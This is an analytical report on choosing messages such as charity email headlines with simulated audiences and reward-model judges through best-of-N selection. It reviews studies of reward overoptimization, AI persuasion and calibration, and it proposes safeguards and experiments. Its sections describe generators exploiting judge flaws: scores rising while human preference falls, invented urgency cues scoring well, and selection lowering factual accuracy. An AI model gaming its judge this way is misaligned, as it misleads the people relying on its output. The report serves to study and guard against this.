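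Both SimGym papers propose going much further, with software that generates changes to a shop, tests them on the agents and shows the merchant the most promising ones. This is best-of-N with a simulated audience, and neither paper tests whether the changes that do best with the agents would also do best with real customers. Li and colleagues warn that automated design could reinforce manipulative patterns. Their agent profiles might encourage this, because those for budget-minded shoppers include an instruction to respond to urgency cues. A generator could then score well by adding countdown timers, even in a shop whose customers have learned to ignore them.

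## Messages chosen or written by a model, then tested on people

Most of the evidence so far concerns how well a simulator ranks text that people had already written and tested. The charity instead uses the simulator to choose a message, and supporters then respond to it. A few experiments have directly measured how people respond to text chosen this way, ranging from summaries to political arguments. The selected text usually did better with people than unselected text, but the gains varied widely, and some choices were no better than random ones.

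### Judges trained on human responses

Two early experiments at OpenAI used reward models trained on people's choices between texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write summaries that scored well with such a model. At first, people liked the summaries more, but as training went on, they liked them less even though the scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues later traced the same rise and fall using a gold model in place of people.

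Milder selection worked well in *WebGPT* (2021). Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had a model answer questions using web searches, and a reward model picked the best of 64 answers. People preferred the pick to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time. If readers all ranked answers the same way and the reward model matched their ranking, its pick would have won about 98% of the time (64/65). The reward model therefore captured only part of the possible gain, though some of the gap comes from readers disagreeing with one another.

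The largest test of selection on persuasive text is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). An AI argued for a position on a British political issue in a text conversation, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. As the judge, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's view would move. At each turn, the generator wrote at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in a later study, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The two studies had 27,605 and 19,812 participants respectively, though only some of them talked to an AI that used selection.

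Two open Llama models moved people's views 2.32 points further with selection than without it. Selection raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection helped much less with models that companies had already trained heavily, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. For these models, it made no difference in the first study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the second, for a weighted average of 0.63.

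The number of candidates can't explain much of the difference between the two studies, because going from 12 candidates to 20 raises the expected maximum only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the heavily trained models gave more consistent replies, so the judge had less variation to choose from, as in a pool of near-identical headlines.

Choosing among more varied options seems to work better. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, prompt and training would persuade people most, and used it to pick 500 conversations that were not in the data used to fit it. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The charity might gain more by varying its briefs than by running one brief more often.

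The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, but the gain was only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One possible reason is the optimizer's curse. Each dialogue had a single participant, so many of the most persuasive ones may have involved people who were easy to persuade.

Selection also lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. False claims don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The judge apparently tended to choose replies with more factual claims, some of them wrong. But selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation, and the researchers estimate that each extra claim goes with 0.30 points of persuasion. That accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points,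 so the judge must have selected for other qualities too.

These conversations show a limit of KL divergence as a measure of risk. Choosing the best of 12 replies shifts the output by up to 1.57 nats, and these divergences add up over a conversation. After seven turns, the average length, the total is up to 11 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 160,000 whole conversations. But the generator writes only 84 replies in those seven turns, so a flaw found in one reply in 100,000 would reach fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Choosing among a few replies at each turn therefore exposes people to far fewer rare flaws than choosing once from a very large pool with the same divergence.

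A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), did not depend on a trained judge of this kind. The researchers prompted current models to argue with information, and the models moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The models were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it could supply quickly. When they limited it to replies of about 51 words at human speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. A headline has even less room for information, so the charity shouldn't expect a similar advantage from its generator.

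Meta's advertising test is the best evidence on real behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained their judge on about 7 million pairs of ads, and it picked the ad with the higher click rate in about 57% of new pairs. By the formula in the section on headlines, that implies a ρ of only 0.22. The true ρ is probably higher, because some ads had the higher click rate by luck. With 2,000 views each, the minimum in the data, two ads with the same true click rate of 3% would typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points in their measured rates.

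Even so, training a generator against this weak judge raised advertisers' click rates from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, the 6.7% relative improvement reported earlier. The 95% interval for that improvement runs from just under 1% to about 13%. Simply dividing total clicks by total views in each group gives a larger gain, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

The gain can't all be attributed to the judge. Advertisers read the suggestions, chose which to use and could edit them, and Meta's delivery system then used real clicks to favour the versions that performed best. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions without creating more ads, so the delivery system had more versions of each ad to choose from, and some of the gain may have come from its selection.

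The team also tested an earlier version of the model rather than the one the judge scored highest, because when training went on too long, the scores kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They chose that version using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings. The 6.7% result therefore came from optimizing against a weak judge, with people stopping the optimization in time.

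Meta compared its new model with an older AI model, so the result doesn't show that the new one writes better ads than people do. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to the charity's question, because its target is to get more clicks than the text a merchant or platform had written for the same item.

### Judges that are only prompted

The closest early test of the charity's method is in Liu, Yen and colleagues' *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023). They wrote eight scenarios, such as an airline representative speaking to the press after a crash, a shopper haggling over a vase and a student writing a dating profile. For each scenario, GPT-4 wrote three ordinary pieces of advice and one "unorthodox" piece. It then wrote three messages for each piece of advice and each pair of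 pieces, for a total of 30 per scenario.

GPT-4 also listed the audiences that mattered and gave each a description and a weight. It then played each audience in turn and compared every pair of messages, and the message with the best overall record won. Nobody trained GPT-4 on human responses to such messages. Separately, 652 people in the UK rated the messages from 0 (very harmful to the speaker's goal) to 10 (very helpful), with 20 ratings per message.

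The table shows how often GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on which of two messages was better, and how the chosen message compared with the average of the 30 messages. The last column divides the chosen message's lead over that average by the standard deviation of the 30 messages' average ratings.

| Scenario | Agreement on pairs | Average message | Chosen message | Lead in standard deviations |
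|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 63% | 6.03 | 7.95 | 2.9 |
| Marriage argument | 65% | 6.18 | 7.80 | 2.1 |
| Product launch | 67% | 6.03 | 7.05 | 1.8 |
| Barista and customer | 64% | 4.08 | 5.40 | 0.7 |
| Sharing secrets | 78% | 5.36 | 5.55 | 0.2 |
| White lie on a date | 43% | 6.75 | 6.70 | −0.1 |
| Bargaining | 53% | 5.95 | 5.85 | −0.2 |
| Dating profile | 41% | 5.41 | 5.05 | −0.5 |

The average lead is 0.86 standard deviations, about 42% of what a perfect judge would gain from 30 messages, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.42 in the normal model. But eight scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the average lead is about −0.2 to 1.9. The individual rows are also uncertain, since a message's average over 20 ratings has a standard error of about half a point. The three negative results therefore don't show that the audience chose worse than chance.

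GPT-4 didn't always choose a good message when it often agreed with people about which message in a pair was better. It agreed with them most often in the scenario about sharing secrets, yet the message it chose there was barely better than average. In the plane crash scenario, it agreed with people less often but chose an excellent message. Some of this is luck, because GPT-4 chose only one winner per scenario.

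In the bargaining scenario, the unorthodox advice was to offer to promote the seller's work on social media in return for a discount. GPT-4 chose a message that used this advice, but people rated such messages 5.56 on average and the others 6.20. The advice had gone into 12 of the 30 messages, so keeping N small would not have kept it out. Without those messages, the simulated audience chose one that people rated 6.60, but Liu and colleagues needed the human ratings to know which advice to remove.

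They also compared the chosen messages with ones that GPT-4 wrote without the advice or the audience. They report that the chosen messages scored on average 0.94 points higher than those from a plain prompt and 0.55 higher than those from a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Those averages count the bargaining scenario twice, once with the bad advice removed. Over the eight scenarios as originally run, the differences are 0.82 and 0.54. Most of the 0.82 came from selection, because the 30 messages were on average only 0.12 points better than the plain prompt's.

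The raters were imagining themselves in each situation, with no real discount or date at stake. Their ratings are a useful check on the simulated audience, which answered much the same hypothetical question, but they are weaker evidence of whether real listeners would have behaved as the raters predicted.

Simulated readers can also rate a rewritten message as better when people do not. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a model rewrote opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, to make them more acceptable to conservatives. In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones. A sample of 179 Republicans read ten headlines, each in its original or rewritten form, and rated how far they trusted it, whether it told the whole story and whether they would consider its point of view. The rewriting had no effect on any of these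 ratings, but simulated readers with the same demographic profiles responded clearly to the rewritten headlines with all six models tested.

All six models came from OpenAI, so their agreement was weak evidence. An editor who relied on the models would have adopted a rewriting method that did not help readers.

In the second experiment, the model changed the headlines' framing as well as their wording, and conservatives did respond better. The simulated readers mostly got the direction right but exaggerated some of the effects. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the new versions, an error that could have led an editor to reject a rewrite that worked. All six predicted that the rewrites would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side. The human results showed no such pattern, so a campaign would have had no basis for using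 the simulation to decide whom to target.

Feroz and Kunst compared originals with rewrites and did not select from a pool, so their results don't show what would happen with a large N. In the human test in *Moloch's Bargain*, people shared the simulated audience's modest preference for a trained model's product descriptions. Together, these results suggest that prompted audiences often predict the direction of people's preferences correctly but are too unreliable to trust on any one decision.

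### Comparing the two kinds of judge

Judges trained on human outcomes rank text better than prompted judges do on the same pairs. The headline tests showed this for clicks. Jung and An cite a similar result from PersuasionBench, where the task is to pick which of two tweets from the same brand got more likes. GPT-4o was right 60% to 62% of the time after seeing ten examples, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on like counts was right 76% to 81% of the time.

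The experiments in which people responded to the selected text don't show such a clear advantage. Meta's trained judge was right on 57% of pairs, and Liu's prompted audience agreed with people 59% of the time on average. These figures don't show that the two judges were equally good, because the tasks were different and random guessing would score differently on each. But neither judge had to be very accurate for its choices to help on average.

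The two kinds of judge differ more clearly in how they failed. Liu's audience did well on some topics and no better than chance on others, and its answers gave no sign of which were which. It chose well for the two public announcements and the marriage argument but badly for the two dating scenarios, so there is no obvious rule for predicting how it would do on a flood appeal. The trained judges learned from the same kinds of text and audience they were later used for, which should make such gaps less likely. Their known failures came when the candidates were too alike or the optimization went on too long.

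Few organisations have the data to train a judge, so most users need to know whether selecting messages with a prompted audience works better than not selecting, and at what N that advantage ends.

### An experiment that varies N

None of these experiments varied N widely with a prompted audience and measured people's responses at each N. Liu and colleagues always chose from 30 messages, and *Moloch's Bargain* had personas choose between two. The confirmed declines in people's responses came from training a generator against a reward model. These experiments don't show whether real response also falls when a prompted audience chooses from thousands of candidates, or at what N it would start to fall.

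The charity could run such an experiment on its own mailing list. For each appeal, the staff would generate 10,000 headlines from a fixed brief, have the panel score them all, and lock the scores. They would then draw random sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 headlines and take the top scorer from each, breaking ties by a rule written down in advance. The set of one provides an unselected headline for comparison. They would randomly divide the supporters into five groups, send each group one of the five headlines, and count clicks, donations and unsubscriptions over a fixed period. Clicks alone are not enough because a misleading headline may increase clicks but reduce donations.

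A test has to cover a wide range of N. In the earlier example of a good panel that overrates invented deadlines, the expected gain at N = 100 was 1.17 standard deviations. A weak panel without that flaw (ρ = 0.3) would gain only 0.75. A test that stopped at 100 headlines would therefore rank the flawed panel higher, even though at 10,000 that panel would almost always select a headline two standard deviations worse than average.

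Testing one appeal would not be enough, however many supporters received it. With a weak simulated panel, how well the winning headline does with real readers varies from one pool of candidates to the next almost as much as it would for a headline picked at random. The experiment therefore has to average over many winners as well as many readers.

Suppose the charity repeats the experiment for ten appeals and sends each to all 50,000 supporters, so that each value of N is tested with 100,000 emails. If click rates average 1% and vary between headlines with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the charity would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations between two values of N. The drop caused by invented deadlines between N = 100 and N = 10,000 is 3.2 standard deviations, so the experiment would almost certainly detect it.

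The ordinary benefit of a larger N is much harder to measure. For the weak panel, going from 10 headlines to 1,000 adds about 0.5 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 110 winning headlines and 1.3 million emails for each of the two values of N. A large advertising platform or a group of charities could manage this. One small charity could not, but the result it most needs to know about is the easiest to detect.

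The staff would need a plan for winners that they can't honestly send. If they quietly replaced a winning headline because it contained an invented deadline, they would hide the failure the experiment was looking for. They could instead record each rejected winner as a failure at that N, and report how often this happened alongside the click rates. If recruited readers also rated the rejected headlines in a survey and received an explanation afterwards, the charity would learn how people respond to them without misleading its supporters.

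A second judge, trained on past clicks, could choose from the same sets of headlines, which would provide the missing comparison between the two kinds of judge. Because both judges would share the group that gets an unselected headline, the test would need nine groups instead of five, and more appeals to reach the same precision. If response fell at large N only for the prompted panel, the panel's own errors would be the likely cause. If it fell for both judges, the generator would probably be producing headlines that neither could assess.

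## Ways to keep selection tied to real response

The charity could learn how far to trust its panel from an experiment that varies N, but most organisations have much less human data than that would require. They can still use what they have to forecast how real people will respond to the winning headline, or to choose a better one.

### Better forecasts and better choices

A monotone correction improves the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Shrinkage by a single factor and Amazon's calibration are both monotone.

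Such a correction does help when the charity can also choose a headline from outside the pool. Suppose the weak panel (ρ = 0.3) predicts 2.08% for its top-scoring headline, which shrinkage corrects to 1.10%. If the fundraiser's own headline reliably gets 1.15%, the charity would replace it based on the raw score but keep it based on the corrected one.

A correction can change which headline in the pool wins only if it changes their order. It could use information besides the score, such as whether the headline is a question. It could also lower the forecast for the very highest scores, if headlines with those scores get fewer clicks than lower-scoring ones. Either way, the charity needs real responses to those kinds of headlines.

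### What calibration assumes

Persson and colleagues work out when a calibrated simulation can replace an A/B test. They borrow the idea of a surrogate outcome from medicine, where trials sometimes measure something like a blood marker because the outcome that matters takes years to observe. Here the surrogate is the model's answer, Y*, and the outcome that matters is the human response, Y.

The charity would start with headlines that have both simulated scores and real clicks, and use them to estimate a calibration function:

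μ(x, y*) = average of Y when X = x and Y* = y*

X is whatever else the charity knows beforehand, such as the type of supporter. The panel would then score a new headline and an old one, and the charity would convert each score with μ and compare the averages:

estimated effect = average of μ(X, Y*) for the new headline − average of μ(X, Y*) for the old one

The panel's scores don't have to resemble click rates, because μ converts them. But the estimate is correct only if the surrogacy and comparability assumptions hold.

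Surrogacy means that once we know X and Y*, knowing which headline a person saw doesn't help us predict their response any better. It fails if the panel gives a question headline and a statement headline the same score but supporters click the question less. Comparability means that μ is the same for the new headlines as for the ones with human data, and that the human data cover the same range of scores.

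Past tests can expose a failure of surrogacy. The calibrated forecasts should be right on average for each version when checked against human data not used to fit μ. Passing this test doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for a new kind of headline. In one of Persson and colleagues' simulations, a calibration learned from two old treatments underestimated the effect of a new one by 0.14, when the true effect was 0.72. The new treatment affected people in a way that the simulated answers did not reflect.

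Persson and colleagues doubt that surrogacy holds for models with only general knowledge of people, or for models trained on a company's ordinary records, which contain little about how people react to changes. Surrogacy is more plausible for a model trained on past experiments, like the headline models trained on clicks, if the new version resembles those already tested.

Random variation in the model's answers weakens the estimate too. In a simple linear case, calibration on the average of K draws recovers this share of the true effect:

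D / (D + s²/K)

D is the variance of the model's average answer among cases with the same X, and s² is the variance from one draw to the next. If the two are equal, one draw recovers half the effect and averaging ten draws recovers 91%. Averaging can also improve the choice of winner because it reduces random error in the ranking.

Persson and colleagues tried all this on their 417 Upworthy tests of question headlines, averaging ten of the model's answers for each headline.

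| Source of the estimate | Effect of using a question (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Model, linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Model, boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Model, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

(Boosted trees and random forests are methods that can fit curves of almost any shape.)

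The last two estimates are still about a third smaller than the human effect. They no longer differ significantly from it, and the paper describes the gap as closed, but they are too imprecise to rule out a real shortfall. The calibration also used human results from 3,603 tests, far more than a small charity has.

Heavy selection strains comparability mainly because it leaves too little human data at the high scores where winners fall. If all the headlines come from the same generator, a selected headline is, on average, as good as any other headline with the same score. But only about six headlines in 10,000 score as high as the typical winner of 1,000. A calibration sample of 100 random headlines would probably contain none, so the charity would have to extrapolate the top of the curve from lower scores.

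The distributions of winners' scores and ordinary scores overlap by 30% when N is 10, 5.5% when N is 100 and 0.8% when N is 1,000. Persson and colleagues derive a limit on the error that poor overlap can cause, but it is too loose to help here. When they calibrated on older Upworthy tests and predicted newer ones, the limit was 330 percentage points and the actual error was at most 0.013.

### When a simulated lead is enough

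In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who also co-authored the surrogacy framework, describes a method for deciding when a company can launch a change based on offline scores, without a live test. The method needs a record of past changes, including each change's lead in offline score and its effect in a live test. If the true effects and the errors in the scores are normally distributed, the company can use this record to calculate the probability that a change with a given lead does harm. It launches the change if that probability is at most, say, 10%, drops it if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, and otherwise runs a live test.

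Under this rule, the charity would run a live test of the weak panel's winner. The best of 1,000 headlines has an expected gain of 0.97 standard deviations, with an uncertainty of 0.95, so it has about a 15% chance of being worse than the pool's average headline. If ρ were 0.6, that chance would be under 1%. When changes are ordinary rather than the best of 1,000, even good scores replace few tests. In Schultzberg's main example, the true effects on score and outcome have a squared correlation of 0.6, but 80% of changes still need a test under the rule, while 14% are launched and 6% are dropped.

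Schultzberg also tried the rule on 183 Upworthy tests. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline showed readers what they would get, and after a correction for noise, differences in this rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in click effects. Under the rule, a headline would have needed a lead of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a live test. GPT-4o-mini rated clarity, not likely clicks, so the result doesn't show how a panel asked to predict clicks would do.

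The past changes have to be similar to the new one. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the scores have no predictive value within either of two kinds of change, but pooling the two gives a squared correlation of 0.81. A charity's record of headlines written by its fundraiser might therefore be a poor guide to headlines selected from 1,000 candidates. The record also has to be large. In simulations with a 5% limit on harmful launches, 20% of the rules fitted to 100 past changes exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those fitted to 400.

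A judge that is more accurate on one system's replies than on the other's can get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old system but 87% of good replies from the new one, and recognises 95% of bad replies from both. If the new system raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, the judge's scores will show a fall of 0.25 points. Scoring more replies makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it.

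### Changing the selection rule

The simplest precaution is to use a smaller N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this makes a rare flaw less likely to turn up. In the earlier example of invented deadlines, the best N was about 65.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how a judge that is accurate on typical text can still fail at large N. Best-of-N returns any headline at most N times as often as the generator writes it. So if the panel's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary headlines is ε, its typical error on winners is at most √N × ε. With an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is 0.16 for N = 10 and 0.5 for N = 100. The error on winners grows much more slowly if the panel's errors are normally distributed, but Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst cases the loss does grow with √N. A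 larger N also makes the pool more likely to contain something good, so the best N balances that gain against the added error. By their formula, halving the panel's error raises the best N by only about 60%.

Soft best-of-n keeps the large pool but doesn't always take the top scorer. In the version that Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the charity would pick headline i with a probability proportional to

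e^(score of i / λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ makes the choice random. Verdun and colleagues prove that with enough candidates, the method comes close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. They illustrate this with a toy generator with three possible outputs.

But that trade still uses the simulated score. Suppose the charity measures scores in standard deviations and sets λ to 0.5. With a large pool, the chosen headline's average score would be about 2 if the panel had no special flaw. Now suppose one headline in 1,000 has an invented deadline and the panel scores all of these at 4. With 10,000 headlines, soft selection would pick one of these a little under 30% of the time, while taking the top scorer would do so 73% of the time. If the panel scored them at 6, soft selection would pick one about 96% of the time. Taking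 the top scorer from a pool of 30 headlines also gives an average score of about 2, and only 3% of such pools would contain an invented deadline.

Huang and colleagues' own method, which they call inference-time pessimism, limits how strongly selection can favour any one text. For the charity it would work as follows:

1. Generate N headlines and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over all the headlines equals 1. A larger β gives a lower cut-off and milder selection.
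3. Go through the headlines in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its lead over the cut-off, and send the first one accepted.

Under this rule, a headline's chance of being selected is at most (highest possible score − c)/β times its chance of being generated in a single draw, however large N is. If that limit is 20, a flaw found in one generated headline in 1,000 will appear in at most about 2% of emails. Picking the best of 20 headlines has the same limit, but gives the charity only 20 to choose from. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, and that no method can have a much better one.

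The measured benefit is less impressive. With a small generator and N at 8,192, the pessimistic rule beat plain best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations of test and reward model, though many differences were not significant. It helped most with weak reward models. On school mathematics problems with the weakest one, plain best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. However, the researchers tuned β for the pessimistic rule but did not tune N for plain best-of-N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reports that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in those experiments, either reaching higher accuracy or needing fewer samples.

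Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unfamiliar texts. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of a text. They then subtract a multiple of the network's error from the score, because the error is larger for unfamiliar texts. On the same kind of school mathematics problems, plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

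On harder reasoning problems that the small network had not trained on, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty added and 22.1% with the penalty alone. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. That could suit problems with one right answer, but the most typical of 1,000 headlines may also be the dullest. The method also needs access to the judge's internal workings, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

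An ensemble scores each text with several judges and uses a conservative score when they disagree, such as the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite papers by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles of reward models can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues write in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. If every judge gives high scores to texts with invented deadlines, even the lowest score for such a text will be high.

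Dooskin tested a related precaution on web page designs, making no prediction unless most of the panel's votes agreed. Requiring the winning side to lead by at least 60% of the votes raised kappa on the statistically significant tests from 0.11 to 0.31, but the panel then made predictions for only half of all tests. In the follow-up batch of 33 unanimous predictions, kappa was −0.10. The panel had judged 31 of those 33 tests in an earlier run and gave the same answer on all 31. Its 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, so it could be unanimous and consistent but still wrong.

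These experiments used mathematics problems, reasoning problems and web pages. None tested a modified selection rule when a prompted panel chooses among many messages for real readers.

### Letting people choose among the finalists

The charity could instead use the panel to shortlist headlines and let real supporters choose among them. For example, it could generate 1,000 headlines and test the weak panel's top 20 on supporters.

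The average simulated score of the top 20 is about 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ at 0.3, their average real response is therefore 0.3 × 2.42 = 0.73 standard deviations above the mean. The finalists still differ in real response almost as much as the whole pool does, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. The best of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, so a perfect human test would find a headline worth

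0.73 + 0.96 × 1.87 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

This assumes that scores and responses are jointly normal, that ρ is the same at the top of the ranking as elsewhere, and that the finalists' real responses are close to normal.

Real tests are noisy. If 50,000 people take part, each of the 20 headlines reaches 2,500 of them and gets about 25 clicks. Chance moves each measured click rate by about 0.2 percentage points, twice the real spread among the headlines. The table gives the real response to the winning headline, in standard deviations, for tests of different sizes.

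| Method | Perfect human test | 500,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone picks from 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People choose from 20 random headlines | 1.87 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| People choose from the panel's top 20 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

(The first row involves no human test.)

The shortlist does best in every column because it uses both sources of information. With 50,000 people, a shortlist of five to ten would do slightly better than one of 20, at about 1.6, because each headline would get more clicks.

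For a single appeal to a small list, though, testing gains very little over using the panel alone, because everyone in the test gets an unproven headline. If the charity tested the 20 finalists on 10,000 of its 50,000 supporters and sent the winner to the rest, it would get about 51 more clicks than with a random headline, compared with 49 more if it sent everyone the panel's favourite. A charity with a million supporters could test on 100,000 of them and get about 1,630 more clicks than with a random headline, compared with 970 more from the panel alone.

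The shortlist also gives some protection against rare flaws. If one headline in 1,000 has an invented deadline and the panel ranks all of these first, a pool of 1,000 will yield about one flawed finalist, which people can reject. But a pool of 10,000 will yield about ten, and a pool of 100,000 will yield enough to fill all 20 places. The charity can guard against this by giving five places to randomly chosen headlines. If the panel has no such flaw, and a perfect test picks the winner, reserving those places would make the winning headline less than 0.1 standard deviations worse.

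### Combining predictions with live clicks

LOLA, the method that Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng proposed in 2024, doesn't separate the shortlist from the test. A model trained on past headline tests predicts each headline's click rate, and the method updates these predictions as visitors respond. It treats a prediction as though it came from some number of earlier views, m. A simple version of the update is

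estimated click rate = (m × predicted rate + real clicks) / (m + real views)

Each new visitor sees the headline with the highest plausible click rate, given the uncertainty in each estimate. Headlines that do badly soon stop getting traffic. In replays of Upworthy tests, LOLA collected more clicks than a standard A/B test, an adaptive test without predictions, or the predictions alone, particularly when traffic was limited.

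The predictions can come from a simple model. Jung and An cite figures from the LOLA paper showing that a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters picked the winning headline 46.9% of the time, while a much simpler model using sentence embeddings did so 46.3% of the time.

The right m depends on how good the predictions are. In the charity's pool, a score from the weak panel is as informative as showing the headline to about 980 people, which would produce about ten clicks in total. With ρ at 0.6, a score is as informative as about 5,600 views. The panel's scores are therefore useful at first, but real clicks gradually outweigh them.

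Bad predictions can take a long time to correct. If the panel predicts a 5% click rate for a headline whose real rate is 0.8%, and m is 980, the estimate will take about 13,000 real views to fall below 1.1%. To use such a method by email, the charity would have to send its appeal in batches and wait for clicks in between. It would also have to compare headlines within each batch, since supporters may click more in the evening than in the morning.

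### Checking the top of the ranking

The charity's best check is to measure how the panel's favourites do with real people:

1. Generate and score a full pool of 1,000 headlines, using the same brief and panel as for a real appeal, and lock the scores.
2. Have staff read the top 20 and record anything false, pushy or strange.
3. Randomly assign some supporters to get one of the top 20 and others to get a headline drawn at random from the pool. If staff can't honestly send a headline, count it as a failure of the panel.
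4. Compare clicks, donations and unsubscriptions in the two groups.
5. Estimate ρ by dividing the difference in average response between the groups by 2.42 standard deviations of real response.

The correlation within the top 20 headlines would be only about 0.11 even if ρ in the whole pool were 0.3, because their simulated scores are so similar. Noise in the click rates would reduce it further, to about 0.05 with 25 clicks per headline. Comparing the top group with a random one avoids both problems. The standard deviation in step 5 still needs correcting, because chance makes measured click rates vary more than the true rates. Schultzberg subtracts the variance expected from chance.

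An estimate well below the ρ measured on ordinary headlines would suggest that the panel is less reliable for the headlines it scores highest. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ρ of 0.3 from zero, the charity would need about 300,000 emails in each group, so it would have to combine data from many appeals. If the top headlines were two standard deviations worse than average, 35,000 emails in each group would be enough to detect the problem.

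Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of such a test by weighing its cost against the expected cost of a wrong decision. A larger test makes sense when a mistake would be expensive or when the new messages are unlike any the charity has tried.

The human data have to be new, because the optimizer's curse also applies to a prompt that staff chose because it predicted past results well. In Dooskin's study, the unanimous votes had a kappa of about 0.35 on the tests used to develop the method and −0.10 on new tests.

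The charity should repeat the check whenever it changes the generator, the brief or the panel. A new generator may write headlines that are more alike, which lowers ρ, or it may produce a kind of headline that nobody has tested the panel on. Training the generator on the panel's favourites makes this especially likely.

Some checks should continue even when nothing seems to have changed, because supporters' tastes can shift. Schultzberg recommends live-testing a random share of the changes that pass the offline rule. If the charity tests only the winners it doubts, those results can stay the same while the headlines it sends untested get worse.
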